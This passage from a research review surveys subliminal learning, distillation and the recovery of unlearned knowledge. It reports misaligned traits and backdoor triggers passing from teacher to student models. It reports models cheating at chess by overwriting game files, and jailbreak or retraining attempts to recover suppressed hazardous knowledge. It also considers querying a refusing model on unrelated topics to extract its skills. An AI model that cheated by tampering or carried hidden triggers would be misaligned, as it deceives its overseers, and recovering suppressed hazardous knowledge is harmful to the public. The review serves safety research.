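The experiment with the text-only adviser separates the two effects more directly. The student scored 59.8 with the full method, which distills responses given with the teacher's advice, and 52.1 when the distillation step used the student's own successful attempts instead. The advice therefore added 7.7 points beyond what the student could get from its own successes.

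Facts may behave differently from skills. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* used artificial tasks to vary a teacher's extra facts and extra skills separately. As its title indicates, only the skills passed to the student. One likely reason is the reverse divergence it used. Its gradient for the logit of token i is

qᵢ [ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − KL(q‖p)]

where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. Suppose the answer is a name to which the teacher gives 0.99 and the student gives one in a million, because the student is almost sure of a different name. The gradient is then about −0.00002. With the usual divergence, it is qᵢ − pᵢ, or about −0.99, roughly 50,000 times stronger. A skill is easier to pass on in this way if the student already performs the separate steps with reasonable probability and only has to combine them.

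This limit is specific to on-policy training. A student that trains on the teacher's written answers instead gets the full gradient towards the correct name whenever the teacher writes it. The same paper cites work in which on-policy training did teach facts, where the teacher was a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt.

### Moving a fine-tuned skill with five examples

A company may want to move a skill from an old fine-tuned model to a newer one after losing access to the training data. Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues (2026), in *TuneShift-KD*, do this with five real examples. A general language model writes 20 similar questions, and the fine-tuned model and its base version both answer them. The fine-tuned model then scores both answers by their perplexity:

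PPL(y) = exp(−(1/n) Σⱼ ln p(yⱼ))

The method keeps a question only if the fine-tuned model's answer has a perplexity below 1.5 and the base model's answer has a perplexity of 1.5 or more. A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of two thirds per token. This filter is meant to find questions on which fine-tuning changed the answer and left the model confident in it. The process repeats, using the chosen questions as new examples, until the synthetic dataset is as large as the original.

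The method therefore needs very little data, but the copier must be able to get the fine-tuned model's token probabilities, including those for text that another model wrote. The original base model is useful but not essential. When a different general model replaced it, the improvement on GSM8K was 3.8 points instead of 4.8. The filter matters more than the base model. Without the filter, the student's score fell from 40.0% to 36.7%.

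These are the results for a fine-tuned Gemma-2B teacher and a Gemma-7B student.

| Test | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 15.2% | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| Python programming | 40.9% | 37.8% | 51.3% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 31.0% | 38.2% | 45.1% |

Guan and colleagues describe this as transferring specialised knowledge, but the student was already much better at maths than its teacher and still improved. It is unlikely to have learned much maths from a model that gets 85% of the problems wrong. More likely, it learned from the teacher's answers how to set out a solution or present a final answer, which let it use more of its own ability. Knowledge transfer alone also doesn't easily explain the programming result, because the student finished more than 10 points above the teacher. Testing the models on a subject the teacher knew and the student didn't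 would show much more clearly whether five examples are enough to transfer knowledge between models.

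## Whether training on unrelated outputs can transfer a capability

Subliminal learning can pass a trait from teacher to student through text unrelated to that trait, whereas the teachers in the last section wrote about the subject their students were meant to learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Most of its experiments concern tastes and attitudes, such as a fondness for owls, so the paper left open whether skills transfer the same way.

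### Owls and number lists

In the main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. A filter rejected every reply that wasn't a plain list of numbers in the right format, which removed 23% to 38% of them, depending on the trait. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal in many different wordings, the student chose owls much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

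To check whether fine-tuning on any numbers would change a model's preferences, the researchers trained a control student on lists the same model wrote without the owl prompt. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, and a teacher that preferred cats. The original model named cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student trained on the cat-preferring teacher's lists in 91.1%.

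Cloud and colleagues also looked for hidden references that the filter might have missed. They read many of the lists, asked language models to classify them, and showed them to a model as examples in its prompt. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. The lists also mostly failed to influence students built on a different base model, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports exceptions. If the numbers had meant "owl" in any ordinary sense, they should have influenced those students too.

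Cloud and colleagues also found the effect beyond animal preferences and number data, including with computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In one case, the teacher was a misaligned model, meaning one with harmful tendencies. They trained the student only on the teacher's correct and harmless-looking solutions, but it still gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

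The strength of the transfer depends heavily on the prompts. When Li and colleagues had the cat-loving teacher continue random numbers, its student named cats 90.8% of the time. The rate was 63.1% when the prompts were random gibberish and 34.3% when they were medical questions. Someone copying a model with ordinary questions on an unrelated subject would therefore get a weaker effect than in the number experiments.

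A student can also fail to show what it learned outside the exact context of its training, which would make a transferred skill hard to use. In one test in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. Under the same system prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default system prompt.

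### A digit classifier that never saw a digit

Cloud and colleagues produced the same effect in a network small enough to analyse. The network takes an image and computes 13 scores, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three that stand for nothing. The teacher trains on handwritten digits using only the ten digit scores. The student starts from the same random parameters as the teacher did, and trains only to match the teacher's three meaningless scores on images of random noise. The experiment resembles the one with the missing 3s, but this student trains without any digit images, labels or digit scores. It still recognises more than half of the real digits in the test set, compared with about 10% for guessing.

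*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs of this experiment with different random starts. The students averaged 55.3%, but individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. Li and colleagues reached 75.2% in a similar experiment, compared with 9.5% when student and teacher started from different parameters. Their student reached about 83% when it had more meaningless scores to match, and most of the gain came from the first five to ten scores.

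The meaningless scores are informative because the network computes them from the same hidden layers as the digit scores. For example, a network might use one adjustable hidden number, a, to compute a digit score of 3a and a meaningless score of 2a. The teacher and student both start with a = 1, so their scores are 3 and 2. Training the teacher on digits raises its a to 1.5, which raises its digit score to 4.5 and, as a side effect, its meaningless score to 3. Training the student to match that meaningless score raises its a to 1.5, so its digit score also rises to 4.5.

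Li and colleagues checked this explanation by freezing parts of the student. When only the hidden layers could change, the student still reached 73.1%. When only the final layer that produces the meaningless scores could change, it stayed at 8.4%, the same as without distillation. They also found that noise images worked better than real digits. They attribute this to real digits being so alike that they exercise less of the hidden layers than noise does.

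### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect when teacher and student start from the same parameters. If the teacher takes one small training step, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs, the student's step cannot move it away from the teacher. Unless the two steps are at right angles, the student also improves at whatever the teacher was training on. For example, if the teacher's step made it more likely to answer "owl", the student would then become more likely to answer "owl" too, even if it was matching outputs about tax law.

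The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's w + D, so D is what the teacher has learned since they parted. On an input x, their outputs differ by

(w + D)·x − w·x = D·x

The student's loss is half the square of this difference, and a gradient step with learning rate η changes its weights by

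s = η (D·x) x

To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its product with D:

s·D = η (D·x)²

A square is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever x is. The step must be small, because a large one could overshoot.

The guarantee covers only the direction of the step. Suppose the teacher has learned D = (1, 2) and the student trains only on the input x = (1, 0). Then D·x = 1 and the first step is η(1, 0), which changes only the first weight. With η = 0.1, fifty steps bring that weight to within 1% of the teacher's. The second weight, which accounts for the larger part of what the teacher learned, never changes with this input. With x = (2, −1), D·x = 0, so the two models already agree on that input and the student learns nothing.

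Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the same result for networks in general. The student's first step is proportional to

JᵀJD

where J is a table of how strongly each visible output responds to each parameter near the shared starting point. Multiplying by D gives the squared length of JD, which again can't be negative. If part of what the teacher learned has no effect on the visible outputs, J turns it into zero and the student can't learn it from them.

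Zhang and Chen also measured how much of a capability transfers when the student sees only the teacher's ordinary outputs on another task. They trained small networks on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then retrained a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started as a copy of the original network and learned to match the teacher's digit scores on pictures of digits. A very narrow network picked up about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion. Wider networks picked up less, and small convolutional networks almost none. The paper's quantum networks picked up nearly all of it. In classical networks, noise images and spare outputs therefore seem to transfer capabilities unusually well, and a student that sees only ordinary answers to ordinary inputs may learn very little about anything else.

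The theorem differs from practice in other ways. It assumes a single training step for each model, while real training takes thousands. It covers students that match the teacher's probabilities on unfiltered outputs, while the owl experiment used filtered, sampled text. It also allows the student's step to be almost at right angles to the teacher's, in which case hardly anything would transfer. The theorem alone therefore gives little reason to expect a preference for owls to spread through lists of numbers.

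Kitkana and Arora's measurements help explain why the capability transfers anyway. In their digit classifier, the training step that matched the meaningless scores was nearly at right angles to the step that would have improved digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the cosine was positive on 78% of steps, and the small contributions added up. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student still matched the meaningless scores just as well.

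### A made-up function, taught through word lists

In a 2025 online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested a harder test than the paper's owl experiment. A model would be taught a made-up constant a couple of hundred digits long, and a student would be trained on that model's unrelated writing, then asked to recite the constant. The reader expected the student to fail, arguing that fine-tuning pushes a model in some direction and that unrelated outputs reveal that direction only roughly. In the reader's view, this might make a student more likely to show behaviour it already had, but wouldn't teach it anything new. One of the paper's authors also doubted that a password or number sequence of arbitrary length would transfer, and mentioned that an attempt to pass on wealth-seeking behaviour had failed.

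In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether anything new can transfer, using a function instead of a constant. They built a small network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. Because the parameters are random, no language model could have come across this function in pre-training. The teacher, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed 50,000 worked examples to learn it well.

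The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions. The researchers discarded every prompt and reply that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt. The student started from the same Qwen model and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely tokens at each position. The researchers filtered these tokens too, so the student couldn't learn from the probability of "seven" where the teacher had written something else.

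They scored each model by

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the correct output, ŷ is the model's answer and ȳ is the average correct output. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. The student scored 0.38, so its squared errors were 62% as large as those from always giving the average. The teacher scored 0.92. Before this training, the model could hardly attempt the task, and only 3 of its 3,000 answers even consisted of four whole numbers.

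The researchers also fitted a linear formula, which can only weight the four inputs and add them up. It scored 0.27, so a student that beats it must have learned some of the function's nonlinear shape. The comparison is demanding because they fitted the formula to real examples of the task and trained the student on none. However, the 0.38 comes from the best of three random functions.

| Random function | Linear formula | Student | Teacher |
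|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The first two students scored slightly below the linear formula overall. All three beat it on the second of the four outputs, which the formula predicts badly, so each student learned a little of the function's complicated part. The experiment is good evidence that a student can learn something about an entirely new function from unrelated text, but much weaker evidence that it can learn enough to be useful.

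### Why probabilities worked and sampled text did not

When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the same text without the probabilities, its R² was 0.00. All its answers were four whole numbers, as required, so it had learned the format but nothing measurable about the content. Training on text worked better than training on logits in Nie and colleagues' experiment, but that text was worked maths solutions. A list of nouns contains no reasoning about a random function, so any trace of the function has to be in slight changes to the probabilities.

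Small changes in a model's probabilities are hard to detect from sampled words. Suppose the original model gives some word a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.51. The difference is obvious to someone who can read the probabilities, but someone who sees only the chosen words would have to count about 10,000 samples before the difference was twice the typical sampling error.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a case where they could measure exactly what the student had learned. They made the teacher by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a model's internal activations, and the student had to recover the vector from number sequences. The student recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when given the teacher's full probabilities, but with only sampled tokens it was still far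 off after tens of thousands.

Their explanation extends the linear case above. The outputs respond strongly to some parts of the vector and weakly to others. If λ is the strength of the response to one part and η is the learning rate, then after k steps the student has recovered a share of that part equal to

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

With η = 0.5, ten steps recover 99.9% of a part with λ = 1 but only 5% of a part with λ = 0.01. The weaker part needs about 500 steps to reach 92%. Sampled text adds random error, and its variance in each part grows towards 1/(Nλ), where N is the number of tokens. This limit is 100 times larger for the weaker part, so a student that trains long enough to recover the weaker parts also learns a lot of noise.

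As this predicts, more training on a small set of sampled text eventually made the student worse. With 500 sequences, its error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. With 8,000 sequences, it kept improving until step 880. New samples helped even when they came from the same 500 prompts, so the limit was the number of samples rather than the variety of prompts. Chen, Ding and colleagues tested only steering vectors, so whether the same explanation holds for students that learn a function remains open. The explanation does fit the pattern in *Beyond Owls*, and it suggests that a copier limited to text could partly compensate by using a much larger dataset.

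### Strengthening an ability the student already has

Dubiński and colleagues got better results from ordinary sampled text with a skill the student already had in a weak form. The task was counting how often a given letter appears in a list of 11 to 13 words. The same Qwen model got 27.3% right. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, and removed any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the answers got 44.1% right. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions got 26.6%, so practice in following instructions doesn't explain the gain.

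A repeat of the experiment used LoRA to adjust only the attention layers, which combine information from different words. This teacher scored 95.2%, and its student scored 59.8%, closing nearly half the gap between the original model and the teacher. The teacher's training had stopped at counts of 10, but the student also got 11.1% right when the correct count was between 11 and 15, compared with 0.1% for the original model.

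The contrast with the random function fits part of the 2025 prediction, that unrelated outputs would mostly affect behaviour a model already has. A model that can already spell and count probably needs only a small change to do both more carefully, and sampled text may be enough to convey that change. The prediction was wrong to rule out new abilities altogether, but its reasoning is better supported. The student learned the new function very roughly, as expected if unrelated outputs show only roughly what the teacher has learned.

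### Could a simpler change to the model do the same?

A one-line system prompt can make a model prefer owls without any training. If a prompt could also produce the abilities in *Beyond Owls*, the students might only have learned to behave as if they had been given that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tried several prompts, and the best raised letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%. For the random function, neither a description of the network's structure nor 128 worked examples in the prompt helped enough. Even with the examples, the model's average error was larger than if it had always given the average answer.

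A steering vector is a stronger alternative. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning mostly consists of the student learning a single steering vector. Such a vector pushes the model's activations in the same direction whatever the question, so it could easily make a model fonder of cats but seems less able to hold a complicated skill. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on examples of each task and applied it at a single layer of the model. They compared it with the student on the third random function, using three versions of the inputs.

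| Inputs to the random function | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in the teacher's training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The same numbers plus one half | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| The whole numbers written as English words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

On familiar inputs, the vector did as well as the student despite changing only 2,048 numbers, though it had the advantage of being trained on the task itself. On unfamiliar inputs, it did much worse. Letter counting gave a similar result. The best vector scored 48.8% on counts up to 10 but 0% on higher counts, where the student scored 11.1%.

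The student had therefore learned something broader than one vector at one layer could supply. The comparison doesn't rule out that several vectors combined, or one applied throughout the model, could match it. The student's achievement was still modest, since a single fixed vector worked just as well on the inputs the teacher was trained on.

### Hidden triggers and cheating at chess

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. It is harder to pass on than a preference, because the student has to learn the condition as well as the behaviour. An earlier test, *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, found that the student learned only the behaviour, and showed it weakly whether or not the trigger was present.

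Dubiński and colleagues transferred both parts to a limited extent. Their teacher, based on Qwen3.5-9B, answered in French when the prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. Its students were trained on about 90,000 number lists, along with the teacher's probabilities. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for their teachers, and never when the prompt had a male name or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher hadn't been trained on.

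The three students behind these averages varied widely, answering the female-name prompts in French 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of the time. When the researchers adjusted all the main layers instead of only the attention layers and kept the other settings the same, the rate never rose above 1%. Sampled text could also transfer the backdoor, but it took 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many. That student's rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

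The last experiment tested whether a tendency to cheat would transfer. The models played chess against an engine they could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. A steering vector made the teacher, based on Qwen3.6-27B, cheat in nearly every game. Students trained on its number lists, again with probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% for the original model. Students of ordinary or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3%. The original model could already work with files and sometimes cheated unprompted, so this is stronger evidence about how a tendency spreads than about how a skill does.

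### How far these tasks are from a dangerous skill

An approximate answer to the random function can receive partial credit, but a dangerous skill usually requires getting many separate things right at once. If a task required ten correct steps in a row and a model got each right 60% of the time, about the rate of the best letter-counting student, it would get all ten right about 0.6% of the time. Partial transfer of a skill could still matter if the student was already close to being able to use it.

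Transfer also depends on when the teacher learned the skill. Subliminal learning passes on some of the difference between a teacher and the starting point it shares with the student. Much of a language model's specialised knowledge comes from pre-training, so a student built on the same pre-trained model already has that knowledge without training on the teacher's number lists. The concern is knowledge that the teacher acquired later, for instance through fine-tuning on restricted data. A student that shared only the random parameters from before pre-training would have far more to recover, and the theorem covers only small changes. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, transfer grew as the teacher moved away from the shared start, but weakened once it had moved too far.

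A deliberate copier would also need extensive access to the teacher. The student in *Beyond Owls* needed the teacher's base model and 260,000 replies that included the 32 highest probabilities at every position, which is more probabilities than commercial services typically return. With these, it learned a function with 420 parameters, and learned it poorly. Someone with that much access would normally do better to ask the teacher about the subject directly. Unrelated questions become attractive only if the teacher refuses direct ones, since a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will still continue a list of nouns.

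An accidental transfer is easier to imagine. A laboratory might fine-tune an open-weight model on restricted biology, then use the fine-tuned model to write everyday training text for a public version of the same model. A filter would find no biology in that text. Based on these experiments, the public version could pick up some of the private model's habits, and might improve at things it could already partly do. It would probably learn little or none of the new biology if it trained only on sampled text.

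## Whether teacher and student must share an origin

In the experiments that transferred a skill through unrelated outputs, teacher and student shared a base model or starting parameters. If the effect requires this, few people could exploit it. Most leading commercial models are closed, so an outsider has no copy of the base model to train and would gain nothing from the teacher's number lists. Private models built on open-weight ones would be more exposed. If a company fine-tuned Llama on confidential data and sold access to the result, an outsider could download the original Llama and train it on the fine-tuned model's outputs. A developer's fine-tuning service could also supply a suitable student, but the developer would keep the parameters and could monitor the training.

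### Why a shared origin should matter

The theorem about subliminal learning covers only students that start from the teacher's original parameters. In the linear model used earlier to explain it, suppose the student starts somewhere else, and let G be the teacher's original weights minus the student's. On an input x, the two outputs now differ by (G + D)·x, where D is what the teacher has learned since. The product of the student's step with D becomes

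s·D = η [(G + D)·x] (D·x)

If D·x = 1 and G·x = −5, this is −4η, so the student moves away from what the teacher learned. A control student trained on the unmodified teacher also has to close the gap G, so the difference between the two students' steps still points towards D. Some transfer would therefore remain in a linear model, but it might not in deep networks, because the same parameter can have different functions in two models.

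Early experiments suggested that a teacher's traits don't pass to a student built on a different base model. For example, Dubiński and colleagues note that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In November 2026, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues still treated a shared base model as a requirement in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*.

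*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) offers an explanation that treats the teacher as close to a random network when it writes numbers. A preference for cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, through accidental connections in its parameters. A student with the same connections can learn to like cats from those numbers. In a student with different connections, the numbers might have no effect or might produce a preference for another animal.

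To test this, they added random noise to the parameters of a Gemma model and a Llama model, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the preference (a preference for cats might make the number 9 more likely, because cats have nine lives), noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This supports the idea that accidental connections matter. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when teacher and student have different connections, because both always had the same noise.

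Training settings can also cause a transfer to fail. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats and the same base model. When all its parameters were trained, a student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% when it was trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. They also transferred a preference between different base models, though only weakly.

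Preferences have passed between model families more easily through ordinary prose. In "phantom transfer", a teacher that is fond of, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and filters remove any answer that refers to the country. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, and people and language models can often spot these traces by reading. A student from any family could learn from them, so these results may show only that the filters miss some traces of the preference.

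### Changing one ingredient at a time

GPT-4.1 and Qwen differ in almost every way, so when transfer between them fails, it is unclear which difference matters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* separates the differences using Pythia, a family of small open models made for research. Some Pythia models share an initialisation but read their training text in a different order, some share the order but not the initialisation, and some share neither. The paper also uses OLMo models pre-trained on different collections of text.

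They fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on 10,000 number lists from each teacher. Each student had a control trained with the same settings on numbers from the teacher's unmodified base model. The gain is the student's probability of naming the animal minus the control's, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
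|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initialisation and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
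| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

A student counted only if it named the animal more often than every control for the same pair of models and the same animal. Suppose a student's matched control names dogs 1% of the time, and the highest control, under other settings, names them 3% of the time. A student that names dogs 4% of the time counts, with a gain of 3 points over its matched control, but one at 2.5% does not.

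This strict test is good at showing that transfer exists. Among Pythia models that differed in both initialisation and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students passed. If the teachers' preferences had made no difference, the chance of more than 586 passing would have been only about 5%.

The median gain is a poor guide to what a copier could expect, because it leaves out the 81% of students in that group that didn't pass. Someone who tried one recipe would probably see no clear effect. The median also combines different results for different animals, with 5.6 points for dogs but between 0.4 and 0.9 for cats, lions and pigs. The unmodified small Pythia models gave the animals in these experiments a probability of 0.11% to 1.24%, so a gain of 0.8 points can be large in relative terms and still leave the animal a rare answer.

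A few transfers were also much stronger than the median, including one of 61.1 points. The researchers tried ten teachers and up to 56 sets of student settings for each pair of models, and a copier who knew which trait to look for could run a similar search. But the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. OLMo students showed hardly any such damage, but their gains were smaller.

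Repeating a teacher's training procedure doesn't produce an equally good student. The researchers pre-trained the smallest of these Pythia models again with the original initialisation, data order and version of the training software, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. Small rounding differences can build up over a long run. Transfer between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as between models whose training text came in different orders. Among OLMo models that weren't identical, sharing an initialisation made no detectable difference. An outsider who wants strong transfer through number lists therefore needs the teacher's actual base model, not just knowledge of how the developer trained it.

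### When the probabilities name the animal

The advantage of a shared base model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. These students learned by on-policy distillation, continuing passages of ordinary text. The researchers filtered out any passages that mentioned animals. The teacher's preference for bears still passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Pythia with OLMo and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from this teacher than from one built on the student's own base model.

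Much of this transfer probably wasn't hidden, because the teacher's probabilities can reveal what the text leaves out, as in the earlier example of the secret site in Leeds. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some still passed when both models had the same base. This is what one would expect if the remaining signal depended on shared connections. The method also needs models that divide text into largely the same tokens, and a service that returns the relevant probabilities.

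### What carries the signal

Researchers disagree about what in the number lists carries a preference, and the answer affects whether a skill could pass the same way.

Schrodi and co-authors point to divergence tokens, the rare places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Suppose a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would both continue a list with 412, 87 and 630, but the first would then write 215 and the second 951. Only the last number distinguishes the two teachers. According to Amjith and colleagues, transfer mostly disappears if the student doesn't train on those tokens. To transfer this way, a complicated skill would have to change the teacher's choices at many places in unrelated text. It probably changes few of them, which is consistent with the finding that sampled text didn't pass on the random function. But as Blank and colleagues point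 out, knowing where the signal is doesn't explain how the student turns it into a preference.

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. When they undid the vector's effect on trained students' activations, more than half of the preference disappeared. They argue that steering a model towards cats has some effects that most models would share, such as talking about cats, and others specific to that model, such as favouring certain numbers. Number lists reflect only the model-specific effects, so a different model can't pick up the preference from them. To check this, they steered one model towards a trait and measured whether that helped it predict text written by a model with that trait. Steering helped most reliably when both were the same model. It also helped between two models in the OLMo family, but it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

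Some preferences seem to pass to the student as a broad leaning, which is what a fixed push would convey. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that liked emerald raised its student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). For the colour crimson, however, the student did pick up the teacher's attitude.

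A steering vector doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, precise skills should hardly transfer at all, but the students that learned the random function and letter counting did better than the single vectors they were compared with. The explanation may be incomplete for preferences too. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of teachers with a system prompt didn't behave as if they had learned a fixed vector, and training such a vector directly on those teachers' numbers failed.

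A simpler possible explanation is that the teacher uses some numbers more often than others. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tests this with artificial lists of randomly drawn numbers. The probability of drawing each number matches how often the teacher began its lists with it, and each draw is independent of the neighbouring numbers and the prompt. Students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect.

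The Pythia teachers in this test had learned to stop early and wrote barely more than one number per list, so their lists had little order to lose. OLMo's strongest teachers also mostly wrote single numbers, so short lists don't explain the difference between the families. Number frequencies could plausibly convey a preference for an animal, but frequencies that stay the same for every prompt seem poorly suited to conveying a skill, which is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. The researchers tested the artificial lists only with preferences, and only on students from the teacher's own pre-training run.

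*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* tests how well each of the two kinds of explanation predicts which preferences will rise in the student. In all twelve settings, steering the model with the teacher's vector predicted this better (correlations of 0.35 to 0.81) than changes in output frequencies did (0.28 to 0.72). Every teacher and student had the same base model, so the comparison can't show which explanation holds for unrelated models.

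### The one test with a skill

The successful transfers between models of different origin all involve preferences. Dubiński and colleagues appear to have run the only test with a capability. They trained Nemotron-3-Nano, an open-weight model from Nvidia, on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters. The student scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% for the original Nemotron. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

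This is only weak evidence that skills can't pass between unrelated models. The test had eleven possible answers, each correct equally often, so guessing would score about 9.1%. Nemotron started close to that, whereas the successful Qwen student already had a weak form of the skill to strengthen. A fairer test would use an unrelated student that can already count letters a little, and would give it the teacher's probabilities with the task-related words removed. It would also test several pairs of models in both directions, because swapping teacher and student greatly changed the strength of transfer between some Pythia models.

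## Whether suppressed knowledge returns after training on unrelated material

A student model has to learn everything from its teacher's outputs, but an unlearned model may need only a little further training to recover its suppressed knowledge. Researchers have tested how closely the training material must relate to that knowledge.

Researchers measure the return of knowledge on different scales. One way to compare their results is the share of the lost score that retraining restores:

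R = (score after retraining − score after unlearning) / (score before unlearning − score after unlearning)

If unlearning lowers a score from 80 to 20 and retraining raises it to 65, R, the share of the lost score that retraining recovers, is 45/60, or 75%. This figure can overstate how much knowledge returned, because unlearning often damages general skills too, and almost any sensible training repairs them.

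### What prompting recovered

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used both prompting and retraining to try to recover forgotten material from one unlearned model. They had Yi-6B, an open-weight model, unlearn a collection of research abstracts and computer code in 100 successive rounds, and its accuracy on that material fell from 78.9% to 0%. Rewording the inputs, adding a standard jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's restrictions), and showing the model five examples of the forgotten material all failed to raise accuracy above 0.03%. Storing the parameters at lower precision, which had revived forgotten knowledge in other work, also failed. Retraining on the forgotten material raised accuracy to 78.2%.

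Testing this model with prompts alone would have made the knowledge seem gone, probably because the model was too badly damaged for any prompt to work. Even with slightly gentler settings, the same unlearning method cut accuracy on text the model was supposed to keep from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model's score on school maths from 39.6% to 0%. Prompting has recovered forgotten knowledge from other unlearned models, so it may not fail on models that can still write and reason normally.

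### Related text without the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (*Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, 2024) retrained models on text that covered the forgotten subject but didn't contain the answers to the test questions. In one experiment, they trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, to unlearn hazardous material on biology and computer security. They then picked 15 questions from the WMDP benchmark, found public articles related to each, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background for the retraining.

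A check on this result used 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 5.92 before unlearning. It fell to between 1.00 and 1.67 with three unlearning methods, and retraining raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20, so R was about 83% to 85%. However, the grades measured how relevant an answer was, not whether it was correct, so a model that wrote gibberish after unlearning could gain several points just by becoming fluent again.

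Whether the knowledge appeared to return also depended on the type of test. With RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the forgotten text, retraining easily restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences.

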